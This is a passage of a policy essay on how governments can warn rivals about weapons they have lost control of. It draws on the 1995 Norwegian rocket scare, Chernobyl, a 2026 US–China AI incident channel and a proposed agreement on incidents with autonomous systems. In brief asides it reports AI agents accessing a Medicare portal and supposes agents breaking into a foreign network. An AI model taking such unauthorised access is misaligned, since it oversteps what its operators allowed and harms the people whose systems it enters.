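As with the lone missile, evidence the other side can check is far more convincing than an assurance alone. Speed also helps, especially if the notice arrives before the other side has detected anything, because a government planning a surprise attack has little reason to reveal the weapon.

The notice should give the weapon's position, course and speed, which the other side can check against its own sensor data. It should leave out guesses about the cause, so that the sender doesn't have to change its explanation later, as India did over the BrahMos missile.

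Visible steps are harder to fake than words. If the United States calls the other five vessels home, grounds everything that runs the same software and keeps its bombers where they are, the other government can confirm much of this by satellite or radar. The strongest step is to help the other side stop the weapon, by continuously sending them its position and agreeing in advance that they may sink it. Few attackers would help an enemy destroy their own weapon. But an attacker with hundreds of drones might sacrifice one to make the rest look innocent, so the offer is weaker evidence when many weapons are moving.

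### Why governments hesitate

Helping another government destroy a weapon means revealing something about it. In *Fail-Safe*, a 1962 novel about American bombers sent to Moscow by mistake, the President orders his officers to help the Soviets shoot them down, and some struggle to hand over the secrets. Real officials would face the same difficulty with a drone whose range, sensors or presence in the area was classified. If an intruder had seized the drone, every other rival would also learn from the notice that this was possible.

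Governments may also wait because they fear blame, since a notice puts on record when they knew. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government told no other country for two days, until after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Within a few months, states negotiated a convention on early notice of nuclear accidents. It does not require them to report accidents with nuclear weapons, though the five nuclear powers of the time said they would do so voluntarily. OpenAI's delay in notifying Australia about its agents' access to a Medicare portal suggests that companies hesitate too.

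The most serious fear is that the notice will invite an attack. A government that admits it has lost control of one weapon may seem unable to control the others, and a rival might decide to strike while that government's command is in confusion. This fear is reasonable if the fault affects the whole nuclear force, but mostly misplaced if it affects one vessel or missile, because the rival will probably see the weapon anyway and, without the notice, would have to guess why it is behaving that way.

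Staying silent can also do damage after a harmless incident. The Carter administration did not warn Moscow about NORAD's false alarm of 9 November 1979, and the story reached the newspapers. Five days after the alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote privately to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

A government can also send a good notice that never reaches the people who need it. On 25 January 1995, a four-stage research rocket took off from Andøya, off the coast of northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Norway had written to Russia and other countries in December, giving a launch window of several weeks. The letter reached the foreign ministry in Moscow, but nobody passed it to the crews of the missile warning radars.

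A radar near Murmansk detected the rocket. It was bigger than Norway's earlier research rockets and flew much higher, and on the screen it resembled a missile from an American submarine. Russian officers had reason to take a single missile seriously, because one warhead exploding high above the country could blind its radars before a larger attack. They passed the warning up, and within minutes they had calculated that the rocket would land well outside Russia. It came down near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch. The next day President Yeltsin told reporters that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time.

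Historians disagree about how close this came to war. Peter Pry, a former CIA analyst, treated it in *War Scare* (1999) as one of the most dangerous moments of the nuclear age. Pavel Podvig, an independent specialist on Russia's nuclear forces, thinks the danger was much smaller and has questioned the story of the briefcase. Geoffrey Forden, an American physicist, notes that Russian satellites were watching the American silo fields and would have shown no launches there. Yeltsin's account deserves some caution because the war in Chechnya was going badly and he had reason to want to appear in command. The claim that he was minutes from launching is not well established, although the alarm is.

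Norway's notice was early, accurate and easy to check, but it went to the wrong ministry, which did not pass it on. The sender of an urgent notice should therefore ask the other government to confirm that its warning crews have received it. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to go further by building a joint centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would share launch data, but it never opened.

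### The US–China channel

On 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that the next round of their AI dialogue would follow in November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November. The two countries had already held a first exchange in September as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

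It is unclear whether the November round was held as a separate meeting. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said beforehand that the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards he described a "robust discussion" of trade and AI between the leaders there, but public accounts of the summit do not describe a separate session. Neither government has announced that the channel is open. In Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from 11 November, Bessent still said the two countries were establishing it.

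Neither government has published terms that clearly cover military systems. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) describes the channel as covering serious incidents with each country's superintelligence models. That would fit an AI company's agents breaking into a foreign network, but it poorly describes a patrol vessel's navigation software. Bessent also said that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). That agreement concerns who makes decisions and doesn't address warning the other government, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it. The declaration that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin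 issued on 19 November, printed in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), promises a dialogue on nuclear risks but sets no duty to notify.

The two governments may also have little information to send through the channel. Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that AI companies in both countries don't yet give their governments the information the channel would need. No US federal law specifically requires the companies to report safety incidents, and in China several agencies share oversight. The Pentagon could at least report incidents involving its own vessels, but the Treasury Secretary has been the public face of the dialogue on the American side, so a military warning might have to pass from one department to another before it left Washington.

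A hotline also helps only if the other side answers. The US and Chinese defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008, but when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined the call.

### An agreement on autonomous incidents

In a 2021 paper for the think tank CNAS, *AI and International Stability*, the American military technology specialists Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an international agreement on incidents with autonomous systems. It would be modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, under which American and Soviet warships stayed clear of each other, refrained from mock attacks and used agreed signals. The two navies also met every year to review what had gone wrong.

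An autonomous version would set expectations for how unmanned ships and aircraft behave near other countries' forces, and give militaries a way to explain a machine that did something unexpected. It would need more preparation than the original because a captain can interpret a rule about staying "well clear", but programmers have to turn it into distances and speeds before the vessel leaves port.

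Verification is the main difficulty. An observer can't tell whether software or a remote operator steered a drone towards a destroyer, so a state could harass its rivals and blame the machine. Human Rights Watch and other campaigners want a binding treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons, and they don't accept voluntary measures as a substitute. Chinese officials have long objected that rules for close encounters make it safer for American forces to operate near China's coast, where Beijing doesn't want them. They compare such rules to giving seat belts to speeding drivers. China has also suspended talks under a 1998 maritime safety agreement during political disputes, most recently after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022.

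A narrower agreement would avoid some of these problems. It could require a state to call the other government whenever one of its armed unmanned vehicles is heading towards the other country's territory or forces and its operators can't recall it, whatever the cause. A state could still lie about having lost control, but it would have to let the other side destroy the vehicle, so it could lose one each time it used the lie to cover harassment. The government receiving the call could check the vehicle's position and course on its own radar without seeing the software.
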